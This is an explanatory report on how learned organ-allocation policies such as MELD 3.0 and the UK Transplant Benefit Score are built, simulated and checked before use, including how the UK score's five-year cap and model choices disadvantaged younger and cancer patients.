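# Validating learned allocation policies in medicine before they are used

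## Allocation policies and what can be tested before they are used

An allocation policy is a rule that decides which patient is offered a scarce treatment when it becomes available. Transplant services need such rules because donated organs are in short supply everywhere, and hospitals need them when a crowded intensive care unit has too few ventilators. Many allocation policies are now learned, meaning that their designers fitted a score, a set of weights or the decisions themselves to records of past patients. Learned policies raise the same difficulty whether the fitted model is an ordinary regression, as in several organ scores now in use, or a neural network. A health system has to decide whether to trust the policy before using it on any patient, can rarely run a randomised trial first, and has historical data only from the policy it wants to replace.

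### How a donated organ reaches a patient

A patient first has to get onto the waiting list, and no national formula governs that step in the United States. According to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes US allocation policy, a transplant hospital must evaluate and accept the patient, and each hospital uses its own criteria.

After that, patients wait in a pool rather than on a ranked list, as *Is it really a list?* explains. It is published by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the contractor that built the matching software. When a donor becomes available, the local organ procurement organisation enters the donor's blood type, tissue type and organ condition. The software searches the pool for compatible patients and creates a new ranking for that organ, called a match run. The organisation first offers the organ to the top-ranked patient,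 whose transplant team has one hour to consider the organ, the patient's condition and the logistics. If the team declines, the organisation offers the organ to the next patient.

British practice differs in ways that matter for testing. *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy of the UK transplant authority NHSBT, gives centres 45 minutes to answer an offer. Livers donated after brain death (DBD) go through a national list, and for most adults the offer names a patient, so the centre can accept only for that person. Livers donated after circulatory death (DCD) go first to the transplant centre in whose zone the donor died, and that centre may choose any patient on its own list. A national priority score, the number by which a policy ranks patients, therefore governs the allocation of DBD livers but has little effect on who receives DCD livers.

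Even where the score does determine the order, a high rank brings only an offer. Hann and Neuberger (2023), in *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, stress that these are "offering systems". They cite an analysis of US livers offered between 2007 and 2013, in which centres' adjusted acceptance rates for first-ranked patients ranged from 16% to 58%, and refusals substantially raised patients' odds of dying on the list. Organ procurement organisations also sometimes bypass ranked patients. *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, describes this across several organ types and regions. Forecasting the effect of a new ranking therefore requires forecasting these refusals and bypasses too.

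### Urgency, benefit and waiting time

The simplest policy ranks patients by waiting time and needs no prediction, whereas ranking them by urgency, utility or benefit requires predicting survival. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions of these three terms from British guidelines. Urgency is how soon a patient would die without a transplant, utility is predicted survival with one, and benefit is the difference between survival with and without one. Most countries allocate livers by urgency, but the UK has used benefit since 2018.

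The standard urgency score is MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, which entered US policy in 2002. Cafarella (2022), in *Improving Liver Allocation*, a briefing for the OPTN's board, describes it as a prediction of death on the waiting list within 90 days, expressed on a scale from 6 to 40. The current version, MELD 3.0, took effect in July 2023. For adults the formula is:

MELD 3.0 = 6 + 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 (137 − sodium) − 0.24 (137 − sodium) ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 1.85 (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 (3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine)

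Bilirubin is a pigment that a failing liver stops clearing, INR measures how slowly blood clots, creatinine tracks kidney function, and albumin is a protein the liver makes. A woman with bilirubin 3, sodium 133, INR 1.5, creatinine 1 and albumin 3 has a MELD score of about 19, while a man with the same results scores about 18. Patients with higher scores go first, subject to blood type and distance from the donor. Waiting time plays a smaller part. For instance, among the emergency patients whom US policy places above the MELD ranking, the patient who has waited longest gets 10 points, the same number a patient gets for having the donor's blood type.

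Urgency and benefit can disagree about the same two people. Suppose one liver suits both A and B, and suppose the predictions are perfect.

| Patient | Years without the liver | Years with it | Gain | Gain counted over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 7 | 3 |

Ranking by urgency gives the liver to A, who would otherwise die in six months, and the two patients then live a total of 6 years. Ranking by lifetime benefit gives it to B, which raises the total to 9.5 years. Ranking by waiting time could favour either patient, since the table doesn't show who joined the list first.

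The last column matters because transplant benefit is predicted survival with a transplant minus predicted survival without one *over a stated period*. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* (Goudsmit, Tushuizen and colleagues, 2023) uses five years. With that cut-off, B's nine years count as five, so B's gain drops to 3 and A ranks first on benefit as well, although the predictions are unchanged. The example also assumes that no other liver will become available. If a second suitable liver arrives after a year, a policy that gave A the first one can still help B, but under a policy that chose B first, A will already have died. The value of a ranking therefore depends on which organs and patients arrive over time, which no comparison of two people captures.

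Data can enter such a policy at several points. MELD is a fitted prediction of survival. An acceptance model predicts whether a centre will take an offered organ, and it is usually part of a simulator, where it affects which policy looks best. If a policy adds urgency, expected outcome and distance into one score, its designers can fit the weights to data. An algorithm can also learn the whole rule, taking the organ and the waiting patients as input and returning a decision. All of these also involve human choices. The coefficients of MELD 3.0 came from a regression, but its developers rescaled the result to keep the range that doctors knew, and the OPTN's liver committee restored the cap of 40 to stay consistent with the existing system.

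### Survival curves, censoring and the Cox model

All of these predictions are based on records that end before some patients die. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains that some patients are still alive at the end of follow-up and others have moved away or left the study, so their true survival time is unknown. Statisticians call such patients censored. Dropping them would discard the information that they lived at least as long as they were followed.

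A survival curve plots the share of patients still alive against time. The usual way to draw one, the Kaplan–Meier method, uses each patient's data for as long as the record lasts. *Survival analysis (Kaplan-Meier curves)* gives an example with ten patients. In the first 18 months, one dies and two leave the record (are censored), so survival is 9/10, or 0.9. Of the seven who remain, one dies in the next interval and one leaves, so survival falls to 0.9 × 6/7 = 0.77. One of the remaining five then dies, which lowers it to 0.77 × 4/5 = 0.62. Counting the four censored patients as survivors would have given 0.7, and excluding them would have given 0.5.

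A curve of this kind describes a group. To score an individual, analysts need to relate survival to that person's characteristics, and for this most of them use the model that David Cox published in 1972. It works with the hazard, the rate at which patients who are still alive die at a given moment:

hazard at time t = baseline hazard at time t × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a characteristic, such as the logarithm of bilirubin, and each b is a coefficient estimated from the data. Every patient shares the baseline, and the characteristics multiply it up or down. *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections* (de Ferrante, van Rosmalen and colleagues, 2024) fitted such a model to patients on the waiting list of Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in Germany, the Netherlands and several neighbouring countries. One version gave log bilirubin a coefficient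 of 0.97, which means that doubling a patient's bilirubin roughly doubles the death rate.

Both methods, in their basic form, assume that people who leave the record had the same prospects as comparable people who stayed. This is false on a transplant waiting list, because patients leave when they receive a liver and the policy sends livers to those who are getting sicker. An analyst who treats transplantation as censoring unrelated to prognosis is left with patients healthy enough to be passed over. De Ferrante and colleagues corrected for this by giving extra weight to untransplanted patients who resembled the ones who had left. The correction raised estimated 90-day mortality by about 10 percentage points but did not improve the ordering of patients. A policy that ranks patients only by urgency can therefore tolerate the uncorrected error, since it uses only their order, but a policy that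 ranks them by benefit subtracts one survival estimate from another, so the error directly affects the result.

### The assurance problem

Goudsmit and colleagues give a real counterpart to patients A and B. A patient without liver cancer who had a score of 22 on the version of MELD then in use could expect to live 2 of the next 5 years without a transplant and 4 with one. Nobody can check both numbers on the same person, because one is always a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened under a decision that was not taken. The two estimates also differ in quality. The waiting-list model had a discrimination of 0.86 and the post-transplant model 0.62, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of those who die from those who survive. Calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk, is even harder to examine, and de Ferrante and colleagues write that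 it is unclear how to assess it for predictions of this kind.

Testing a whole policy is harder. Hospital records contain the outcomes of decisions doctors made, and a new policy is worth having only if it changes some of those decisions. The changes will often affect cases for which there is the least evidence. For example, if the old rule almost never gave livers to patients with low scores, there will be few records of how such patients fare after a transplant.

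Patients also compete for livers. In a drug trial, giving one person a tablet doesn't reduce anyone else's supply, so it is reasonable to add up individual effects. But if a new score gives a liver to patient B instead of patient A, A stays on the list and can displace someone else in the next match run. An evaluation of the score should therefore include the effects on patients who would otherwise have received those livers, as well as the predicted gains for the patients it favours.

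### Kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to obtain is accuracy on held-out data. Developers fit the predictor on some patients and test it on the rest. De Ferrante and colleagues split their patients by transplant centre where they could, so that they tested the predictor on hospitals not used to fit it. A good result supports the predictions for patients treated under the old policy, but does not show what happens once the ranking changes.

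Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data collected under a different one. In the simplest version, the analyst keeps the past cases in which the actual decision matches what the new policy would have chosen, and gives more weight to those in which that decision was unlikely. The method fails where doctors never made the decision the new policy would choose, and it gives misleading estimates where they acted on information that nobody recorded.

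An allocation simulator replays or generates a stream of donors and patients, applies the policy, and counts transplants and deaths. It can therefore represent competition for organs, provided its parts behave like the real system. Wood, Weaver and colleagues (2024), in *Principles for simulating the organ allocation system*, argue that a study must first show that its simulator, running the policy in force, reproduces the recorded outcomes of a recent historical period. This check is called input-output validation. The US registry's simulations then change the allocation policy and hold everything else fixed. Wood and colleagues insist that the results describe what would have happened in that past period and should not be read as forecasts.

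A silent trial runs the model on live cases without letting the output affect care. It can expose missing data, late laboratory results or patients unlike those in the training records, but it cannot measure the effect of acting on the output. Only a field trial measures that effect directly, by using the policy for some patients and comparing them with others. If an organ allocation trial randomised individuals within one waiting list, patients in the two arms would compete for the same organs, so a trial would more naturally assign whole regions or time periods to each policy.

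When no trial has taken place, the remaining option is to monitor the policy after launch. HRSA's *Current policy & guidance* page lists reports on MELD 3.0 at three, six and twelve months.

### Why accuracy is not enough

MELD 3.0 went through several of these tests. Its main purpose was to correct a bias against women. Women tend to have less muscle and so produce less creatinine, which makes their kidneys look healthier than they are. Cafarella cites scores for women that are 1 to 2.4 points lower than those of men with equal kidney function. A score can predict deaths well overall and still cause harm through such an error. *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation*, a study of Germany, found that women received transplants at 0.89 times men's rate before MELD-based allocation and 0.77 times afterwards.

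The revision slightly improved accuracy. The C-statistic, roughly the chance that of two patients the one who dies sooner had the higher score, rose from 0.862 to 0.869. The developers' simulations predicted 7,788 waiting-list deaths instead of 7,850, a fall of less than 1%. The US registry ran its own simulation for the OPTN committee and, by Cafarella's account, found that overall transplant rates and mortality might not change at all, while transplant rates for men and women would even out. A more accurate score may barely change total deaths because it redistributes livers without adding to the supply. The C-statistic also averages over all pairs of patients, most of whom never compete for the same organ.

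The results since launch are disputed. UPMC's *MELD 3.0* (2025), the Pittsburgh medical centre's summary of a multi-centre study, compares the year before the change with the year after. The share of women transplanted within 90 days of listing rose from 46.0% to 50.6%, while the share of men rose from 51.7% to 53.8%. The gap in 90-day survival shrank from 2.1 points to 1.1. MDedge's *MELD 3.0 Reduces Sex-Based Liver Transplant Disparities* reports similar findings by the Stanford hepatologist Allison Kwong: the proportion who died or became too sick for transplant fell from 13.5% to 9.1% among women and from 9.8% to 7.4% among men.

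Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, conclude that the revision failed. They found lower 180-day survival for both sexes after the change and no significant narrowing of the gap. Yet their estimate of the gap fell from 0.95 percentage points to 0.51, so the disagreement is partly about whether a smaller gap counts as success. They also censored patients on removal from the list, whereas Kwong's measure counts removal for being too sick as a bad outcome. There is no comparison group to settle how much the formula itself contributed, because every US centre switched at once, and Kwong attributes the improvement among men to technology such as machine perfusion, which keeps donated livers supplied with fluid or blood outside the body and has made more of them usable.

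## The UK liver score and its ranking of younger patients

On 20 March 2018 the UK changed how it offers livers from DBD donors. Until then a liver went first to the transplant centre in whose zone the donor had died, and doctors there chose a patient from their own list, mainly by need. They measured need with the United Kingdom Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (UKELD), a score based on a few blood results. Its developers fitted it to survival on the UK waiting list, where, according to Hann and Neuberger, it predicted outcomes better than MELD. The new National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS) put patients from all seven centres on one national list and ranked most adults by a new Transplant Benefit Score (TBS). The TBS comes from Cox regressions and is not AI in the modern sense.

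### How the score is calculated

Some patients have priority over anyone ranked by the TBS. NHSBT's offering sequence starts with super-urgent patients and continues through small groups, such as people who need a liver together with an intestine, heart or lung. If no centre takes the liver for any of them, the software randomly selects one of two lists. Nine times in ten it selects the list of patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, which the TBS ranks. The other list ranks patients with "variant syndromes" by waiting time. These syndromes are conditions, such as intractable itching, for which UKELD is a poor guide to need.

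On the main list, the software considers patients who have a compatible blood group and weigh within 20 kg of the donor. For each of them it makes two predictions and subtracts one from the other:

TBS = expected survival with this liver (M2) − expected survival on the waiting list (M1)

Each term is the area under a predicted survival curve that covers only the next five years, so neither can exceed 1,826 days. M2 depends on the donor as well as the patient, so the ranking can change from one liver to the next.

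At launch the score used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The current version uses 16 and six. The patient facts include age, type of liver disease, blood results, kidney support, previous abdominal surgery, ascites (fluid in the abdomen) and whether the patient is in hospital. For cancer patients, the score also uses the number and size of tumours and the level of AFP, a protein that some liver tumours release. The donor facts include age, cause of death and diabetes.

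NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating the Estimates Used to Calculate the Estimated Transplant Benefit Score*, a 2021 methods paper, explains how the statisticians fitted the original models. For M1, they modelled the time until a patient died or became too ill for a transplant, using data on 4,827 adults who joined the waiting list between 2006 and 2012. They used the same kind of weighting as de Ferrante and colleagues to correct for patients who left the list because they received a transplant. For M2, they modelled the time until the patient died or the new liver failed, using data on 3,484 transplants from the same years.

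They then split both sets of records by whether the patient had liver cancer, producing four models. The two for cancer patients were based on only 660 complete registrations for M1 and 430 transplants for M2. The M2 models were also poor at distinguishing between patients, and the one for patients without cancer had a discrimination of 0.62.

### The simulation that selected it

In November 2013, NHSBT set up a working group to find the offering system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes the test that decided the choice. The statisticians took registrations that had not been used to fit the models and simulated who would have received each liver under three rankings: by M1 alone (in effect, urgency), by M2 alone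 (in effect, utility), and by the difference between them (the TBS). They compared the results with what had actually happened, and the TBS gave the best combined result on deaths and life-years.

Using unseen patients protects against a model that has memorised chance patterns in its own data. It protects less against a model that is wrong about a whole group, because of how such a simulation counts deaths. The 2021 methods paper sets out the procedure for a later set of runs, which replayed 559 donors and 1,194 registrations from the first year of the scheme. Donors arrive in their real order. For each one, the program lists the patients waiting that day, updates their blood results, and gives the liver to the highest-ranked compatible patient. Some patients who received a transplant in reality don't get one in the simulation, and nobody knows when they would have died without it, so the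 program takes their dates of death from M1. It takes the life-years gained after each simulated transplant from M2.

The models that rank the patients therefore also supply part of the evidence on how well the ranking works. Suppose M1 overestimates how long some group of patients can wait. The ranking will place them too low, and the simulation will record few deaths among them because it uses the same overestimate. The simulated deaths and life-years could both look good even though the policy was failing that group.

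The procedure also has no acceptance model, so every simulated offer succeeds, whereas real centres refuse many. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports 4,419 livers that the random draw sent to the list ranked by the TBS. Centres accepted 2,389 of them (54%) and transplanted them into the patients named in the offers. If no centre accepts a liver for a patient on the ranked lists, the liver goes to a fast-track scheme in which centres choose which of their patients receives it.

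### Deaths after the launch

Allen and colleagues found that waiting-list mortality fell significantly in the first two years of the score's use, that patients lived longer from the day they joined the list, and that survival after transplantation did not worsen.

The early fall in deaths is well documented, but later figures do not show a steady improvement on the old rate. Among adults who joined the list in the three years to March 2017, between 10% and 11% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. In the yearly groups since the launch, the ninety-month review gives a range of 6% to 12%, so in at least one year the figure was slightly worse than under the old system. At two years the range is 9% to 14%, compared with 12% to 14% before. The pandemic explains some of the variation, since centres closed or suspended their less urgent patients. The supply of DCD livers and the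 use of machine perfusion also changed over the same years.

### What the five-year window does to younger patients

Patients A and B from the background section show how the five-year window works. Over a lifetime, B gains 7 years from the liver and A gains 3.5, but B gains only 3 years within the window. A therefore scores 1,278 points to B's 1,096 and gets the first offer.

B represents anyone who could expect to live long after a transplant, usually someone young. A patient group identified this problem in 2015, three years before the launch. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote its response to the official consultation in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The group wrote that the cap would underestimate the life-years younger patients stood to gain. It added that young adults would have to compete directly with everyone else,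 whereas small adults and children had priority for some livers, and that the model did not account for how a long wait affects a career or a family.

A 2024 modelling study from Edinburgh measured the effect using records of patients with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit had assessed between December 2002 and November 2023. Of 2,093 patients, 1,808 had complete data and a UKELD of at least 49, the usual minimum for joining the UK list. The researchers combined these patients' records with representative synthetic data, calculated the scores, and compared patients aged 60 and over with those aged 25 to 49. The table gives medians, with interquartile ranges in brackets.

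| | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| MELD 3.0 | 18 | 18 |
| Predicted days without a transplant | 263 (144–473) | 861 (448–1,164) |
| Predicted days with a transplant | 1,599 (1,563–1,628) | 1,573 (1,525–1,614) |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 (1,116–1,436) | 706 (411–1,095) |

The two groups were equally ill by every standard measure, yet the older patients' median score was nearly twice as high. Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring a liver offer with a UKELD below 49, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very severe disease. The researchers found no such preference for older patients in the scores used in the United States and by Eurotransplant.

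Most of the difference in the table comes from the predictions without a transplant, which are 598 days apart, while the predictions with one are only 26 days apart. The cap removes nearly all the advantage that younger patients would have after a transplant, since most people of any age survive five years. M1 also predicts that an older patient with similar blood results will die much sooner on the waiting list, and this decides the order.

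Older patients may well die sooner without a transplant, so part of the gap in M1 could be accurate. The Edinburgh authors caution that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions less accurate. They also report that deaths on the list had become equal across the age range since 2018, as livers moved from younger patients to older ones. That could count as a success if the purpose of the list is to prevent deaths on it. But NHS Blood and Transplant also promises more life-years from each transplanted liver in *National Liver Offering Scheme*, its public account of the policy. The score can't show whether the policy is delivering them, because it ignores everything after year five.

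Narayanan and colleagues make this their main argument. They distinguish the target, which is the quantity a model predicts, from the construct, which is what its users care about. Here the construct was the whole gain in life and the target was the gain within five years. The developers chose five years because they lacked data from longer follow-up. This cap would have disadvantaged younger patients even if M1 and M2 had been perfectly accurate, and removing age from the inputs would not restore the years that the target leaves out. Narayanan and colleagues point out that public discussion of the score nevertheless concentrated on its inputs, as if any unfairness had to come from them.

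A longer window is the obvious remedy, but a ten-year window would depend even more on assumptions than the present five-year one. Few patients wait more than two years, so M1 already extrapolates for most of those five years. Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting more data or adjusting the ranking until recipients' ages match a distribution that society has agreed on. They consider dropping age a weaker solution, but one that would be easier to defend in public.

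Their essay also describes the *Financial Times* investigation that made the problem public in November 2023. It centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, who discovered by accident that the score existed. Officials repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand it, and she found that her doctors could neither override it nor appeal. An online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, showed her how her age affected the score. A liver specialist told the newspaper that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures are slightly less extreme. A quarter of the younger group scored above 1,095, which overlaps with the bottom quarter of the older group.

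### Whether the score or the national list saved lives

On the same day in 2018, the TBS replaced centres' own judgement of need and a single national list replaced the zones. The national list could have reduced deaths whatever the ranking, because a very sick patient no longer had to wait for a donor to die in the same zone. Every centre switched at once, so no group got one change without the other.

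Narayanan and colleagues suspect that any lives saved came from pooling, from a better measure of need, or from both, and that predicting survival after a transplant contributed little. The Edinburgh data support the point about prediction, because M2 varies much less between patients than M1. In the older group, the middle half of patients spans 65 days on M2 and 329 days on M1. In the younger group, it spans 89 and 716 days. If M2 were the same for everyone, ranking by M2 minus M1 would be identical to ranking by M1 alone. The TBS therefore behaves much like an urgency score, and the donor's characteristics, which enter only through M2, can have little effect on the ranking.

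The simulations can't show how much of the fall in deaths came from pooling. The 2021 paper describes fourteen runs, all of which assumed one national list, and compares their results with a record that includes refusals. Two other runs would separate the causes, one with a national list ranked by UKELD and one that kept the old zones and ranked patients within them by the TBS. Without such runs, the fall in deaths supports the 2018 reform as a whole but gives little evidence about whether subtracting one survival prediction from another works better than a good national urgency score.

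### Why cancer appeared to improve survival

In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Attia, Rowe, Harrison and two other colleagues (2023) pointed out a different fault. According to Narayanan and colleagues, M1 predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without cancer, which lowered their scores. In the first three years of the scheme, excluding the months when it was suspended because of the pandemic, cancer patients rarely received livers through the TBS.

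Prasad and colleagues defended the score in the same journal. According to a reader who commented on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, the defence was that young people with cancer have more stable livers, that they do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. The reader added that MELD also has problems with cancer patients, and another pair of correspondents made the same point.

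NHSBT's own data support the part about stable livers. Among the transplants used to fit the original M2, 24% of the cancer patients had ascites, compared with 58% of the others. Encephalopathy, the confusion that liver failure can cause, was present in 10% of the cancer patients and 33% of the others. M1 did not include either condition. A cancer patient and another patient with identical blood results could therefore differ in ways M1 missed, and the cancer patient might be safer for a while.

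That argument works for the first months but weakens with time, because these patients' tumours may grow until a transplant can no longer help. The historical data contain little information about this risk. Under the old system, half of the cancer patients who received a transplant had waited 72 days or less. According to the 2021 paper, data beyond two years were especially scarce for cancer, yet M1 had to predict survival over five years. In the original model, the size and number of the tumours had no statistically clear effect on survival. Doctors had been giving these patients livers before the tumours could kill them, and a model fitted to the results then made such patients a low priority. Narayanan and colleagues compare this with a well-known model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care.

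The way the score handled the year a patient joined the list probably made things worse. That year was one of the inputs, and the data ended in 2012, so the designers had to choose a year to stand for patients who joined later. They chose the first year in each dataset, which was 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for those with it. According to the coefficients in the 2021 paper, 2006 had the highest death rate of any year for patients without cancer, nearly five times the rate in 2009. For cancer patients, the death rate in 2009 was comparatively low, about half the rate in 2010 and 40% of the rate in 2011. The software therefore scored new patients without cancer as if they had joined in the worst year in the data, and new cancer patients as if they had joined in one of the better years. The cancer estimates are very uncertain, but the choice would have pushed the scores in the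 direction that Attia and colleagues complained of.

Stutchfield led the critics' July 2023 reply to Prasad and colleagues. By then NHSBT had refitted the models. Two years later, seven patient charities cited both the original letter and this reply when they asked whether the adjustment for cancer patients had worked.

### Refits and repairs

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) had noticed the cancer problem before the letter appeared. Its 2020 paper, *Updating Transplant Benefit Score Parameter Estimates*, records the monitoring committee's concern about how few offers went to cancer patients. Before the launch, the Liver Advisory Group, which oversees the policy, had agreed to update the models regularly so that the score would reflect current practice. In November 2019 it agreed to set up a group to examine the effect of an update. The new models went into use almost three years later, on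 4 October 2022.

The models caused part of the delay. A second paper on the refit reports that the first attempts produced "unexpected results", which NHS Blood and Transplant investigated by examining the choice of baseline year. The statisticians had found that the predicted survival curve depended heavily on this choice. They grouped the years and used the most recent group, 2013 to 2016, to represent new patients. They also replaced the long end of the M1 curves, where they had few patients, with curves estimated from other registries and clinical knowledge. This was reasonable, but it means that some of the survival predictions in a score usually described as statistical now depend on expert judgement.

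More data also showed that the original M2 for cancer had been less accurate than it seemed. Its discrimination fell from 0.70 with 430 transplants to about 0.60 with 1,033. The first model had more than 30 factors and few patients, so it may have partly fitted noise, which would explain the drop.

The refit introduced a new fault in how the score treated inpatients. The statisticians kept only statistically significant factors, and being in hospital was one of them. In the refitted M1 for patients without cancer, inpatients had a hazard ratio of 0.55, so the model predicted a 45% *lower* rate of death or removal for them than for outpatients with the same results. In the old model the ratio had been 0.98, practically no effect. Being in hospital also worsened predicted survival after a transplant, so both halves of the subtraction lowered the patient's score. On 23 May 2023, after committee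 discussions, NHSBT set the inpatient factor to zero, more than seven months after the refitted score came into use.

An earlier failure, unrelated to statistics, came from a change to the liver scheme. According to the ninety-month review, this "untested change" went live on 11 September 2019, when NHSBT introduced new offering schemes for kidneys and pancreases, and it altered how many patients appeared by name in the match runs. NHSBT removed it eight days later.

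Outsiders have struggled to check any of this. The 2021 paper reports the effect of age in M1 as two hazard ratios, one for age and one for age squared, and rounds the second to 1.00. For a 60-year-old, the software multiplies the logarithm of that second ratio by 3,600, so the digits lost in rounding determine whether risk rises or falls with age. The figures for bilirubin and creatinine also appear to be swapped in one table of the refitted model.

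### What tests before launch could have found

Anyone with the formula could have found the effect of age, without a trial or outcome data, by scoring a set of past patients, grouping them by age and comparing those with equal UKELD. The Edinburgh team did essentially this six years after the launch. The cancer fault would have shown up in the same patients if someone had added a small tumour to a patient's record, changed nothing else and checked whether predicted survival rose. Narayanan and colleagues believe that using separate models for patients with and without cancer helped to hide the problem, because no single coefficient compares the two groups.

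The pre-launch simulation could have helped if it had reported results by patient group as well as totals. It could have counted how often cancer patients or under-50s reached the top of the list, which doesn't depend on M1 correctly predicting when they would die. NHSBT adopted a similar measure for the 2021 runs, making the share of cancer patients among those named first a primary outcome, but by then cancer patients had been missing out for most of the time the scheme had been running.

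A doctor reading the table of coefficients would have been enough to catch the problem with the inpatient factor. The software change called for a standard engineering check, which is to repeat old match runs on the new version and explain every difference before release. A silent trial would have been especially easy, since the national software could have produced TBS rankings for every donor in 2017 while centres kept choosing patients the old way.

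Other effects would have been hard to predict with any of these methods. The simulations in the 2021 paper left out DCD livers, which centres still give to patients they choose. Once the TBS was in use, doctors could give those livers to the people it passed over. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that often begins in early adulthood. Its statement, *NLOS*, calls these livers a lifeline for some of the charity's members. The harm to younger patients is therefore probably smaller than their scores suggest, and depends on how individual centres respond.

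### The 2025 review

NHSBT began a formal review of the scheme, and the British Liver Trust expected a final report by the summer of 2025. In April 2025 the seven charities submitted a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They asked for an independent peer review of the calculation, a review of the weight given to age, and more emphasis on life-years beyond the five-year cap now that longer follow-up exists. They also wanted the score to include quality of life, which it leaves out because it uses only survival predictions. One patient described in the response had waited more than three years and spent the second unable to do anything but nap on a sofa.

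NHSBT presented draft recommendations at two webinars on 23 September 2025. Six days later, the charity PSC Support described a considerable change of direction. The draft proposed a score based on need that would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD, and said that age should no longer be used as an unadjusted variable. Cancer and variant syndromes would be brought into the same system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses. Patients would get an appeals process and a tool for calculating their own scores. PSC Support backed most of this, but was alarmed to read that changes already agreed for the existing scheme had not been implemented after more than five years. It asked NHSBT to complete them without waiting for the redesign.

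The committee has since finished its work. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin*, NHSBT's newsletter for December 2025 and January 2026, that the review was moving to implementation under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. Rowe co-wrote the letter that exposed the cancer fault. The policy in force since October 2025 still ranks patients by the TBS. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a paper published in July 2026, still describes the TBS as the method for offering DBD livers.

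## Transplant simulators compared with what happened

The simulation behind the UK liver score gave every liver to the highest-ranked compatible patient. American and Eurotransplant simulators also model refused offers, and their developers have checked them against recorded transplants and deaths, mostly under the policy already in force. Few of these checks compare a simulator's predictions with what happened after a policy changed, although policymakers mainly want simulators to predict the effects of such changes.

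### How a simulator works

Eurotransplant's liver simulator is a convenient example because its code is public. *A discrete event simulator for policy evaluation in deceased-donor liver allocation* (De Ferrante, de Rosner-Van Rosmalen and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulator, which holds a waiting list and a queue of dated events. Some events concern a patient, such as new blood results, a change of urgency status, removal from the list or death. The others are donors becoming available. The program takes the earliest event, updates the list and moves on to the next, until it reaches the end date.

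The program needs a complete waiting-list history for every patient, including those who actually received a liver. The UK simulation predicted the missing dates of death with the score's own waiting-list model. For each transplanted patient, Eurotransplant's developers instead find similar people who were still waiting and had a similar 90-day risk of death, pick one at random, and copy that person's later records.

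When a donor arrives, the program does the following:

1. It leaves out patients with an incompatible blood group and skips those whose centre has ruled out such a donor, for instance because of the donor's age.
2. It ranks the remaining patients by the policy under test.
3. It offers the liver to each patient in turn. The acceptance model gives a probability that the centre will say yes, and the program draws a random number to decide.
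4. It records a transplant for the patient who accepts and predicts how long the new liver will last. Some recipients later rejoin the list. More than a tenth of Eurotransplant's liver registrations are for repeat transplants.

The third step has a large effect on who gets the liver. More than half of the livers that Eurotransplant's centres transplanted had first been refused ten or more times. In one real case, centres refused a Dutch donor's liver for an emergency patient in Austria, for all 29 eligible patients at a Croatian centre and for 19 Dutch patients before it went to a Belgian patient in 22nd place with a MELD score of 35.

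Small errors in the acceptance model therefore compound. If each patient has a 10% chance of accepting a liver, the first ten all refuse it 35% of the time. If the true chance is 15%, they all refuse it only 20% of the time. Eurotransplant's simulator tries to capture refusals more closely by modelling first whether the centre would accept the liver for anyone, and then whether it would accept it for the named patient. The simulator also has to allow for livers allocated outside the normal ranking. When time is short, Eurotransplant turns to centres near the donor, and between 20% and 25% of transplanted livers reach recipients through such exceptions.

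### What repeated runs leave out

The simulators use random draws for acceptance decisions and stand-in histories, and some also use them for the order of donors. Analysts therefore run the program many times and report the average and spread of the results. The spread shows how much the results depend on those draws, but it doesn't include errors that every run shares, such as an acceptance model that underestimates how often centres take livers from older donors.

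The Thoracic Simulated Allocation Model (TSAM), which the US transplant registry built for hearts and lungs, normally runs ten times. Lehr, Skeans and Valapour (2020), in *Validating thoracic simulated allocation model predictions for impact of broader geographic sharing*, point out that all ten runs use the same patients and donors, with the donors in a different order each time. The runs are not independent samples, so analysts can't calculate ordinary p-values from them. Ten runs with different patients would probably vary more.

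Adding runs doesn't solve this. De Ferrante and colleagues note that with enough runs, any gap between simulated and recorded results becomes statistically significant, because no simulator is exactly right. They instead report the range that covers the middle 95% of 200 runs, and call the simulator well calibrated for an outcome if the recorded figure falls inside that range. This convention is reasonable, but a noisier simulator passes more easily because its ranges are wider.

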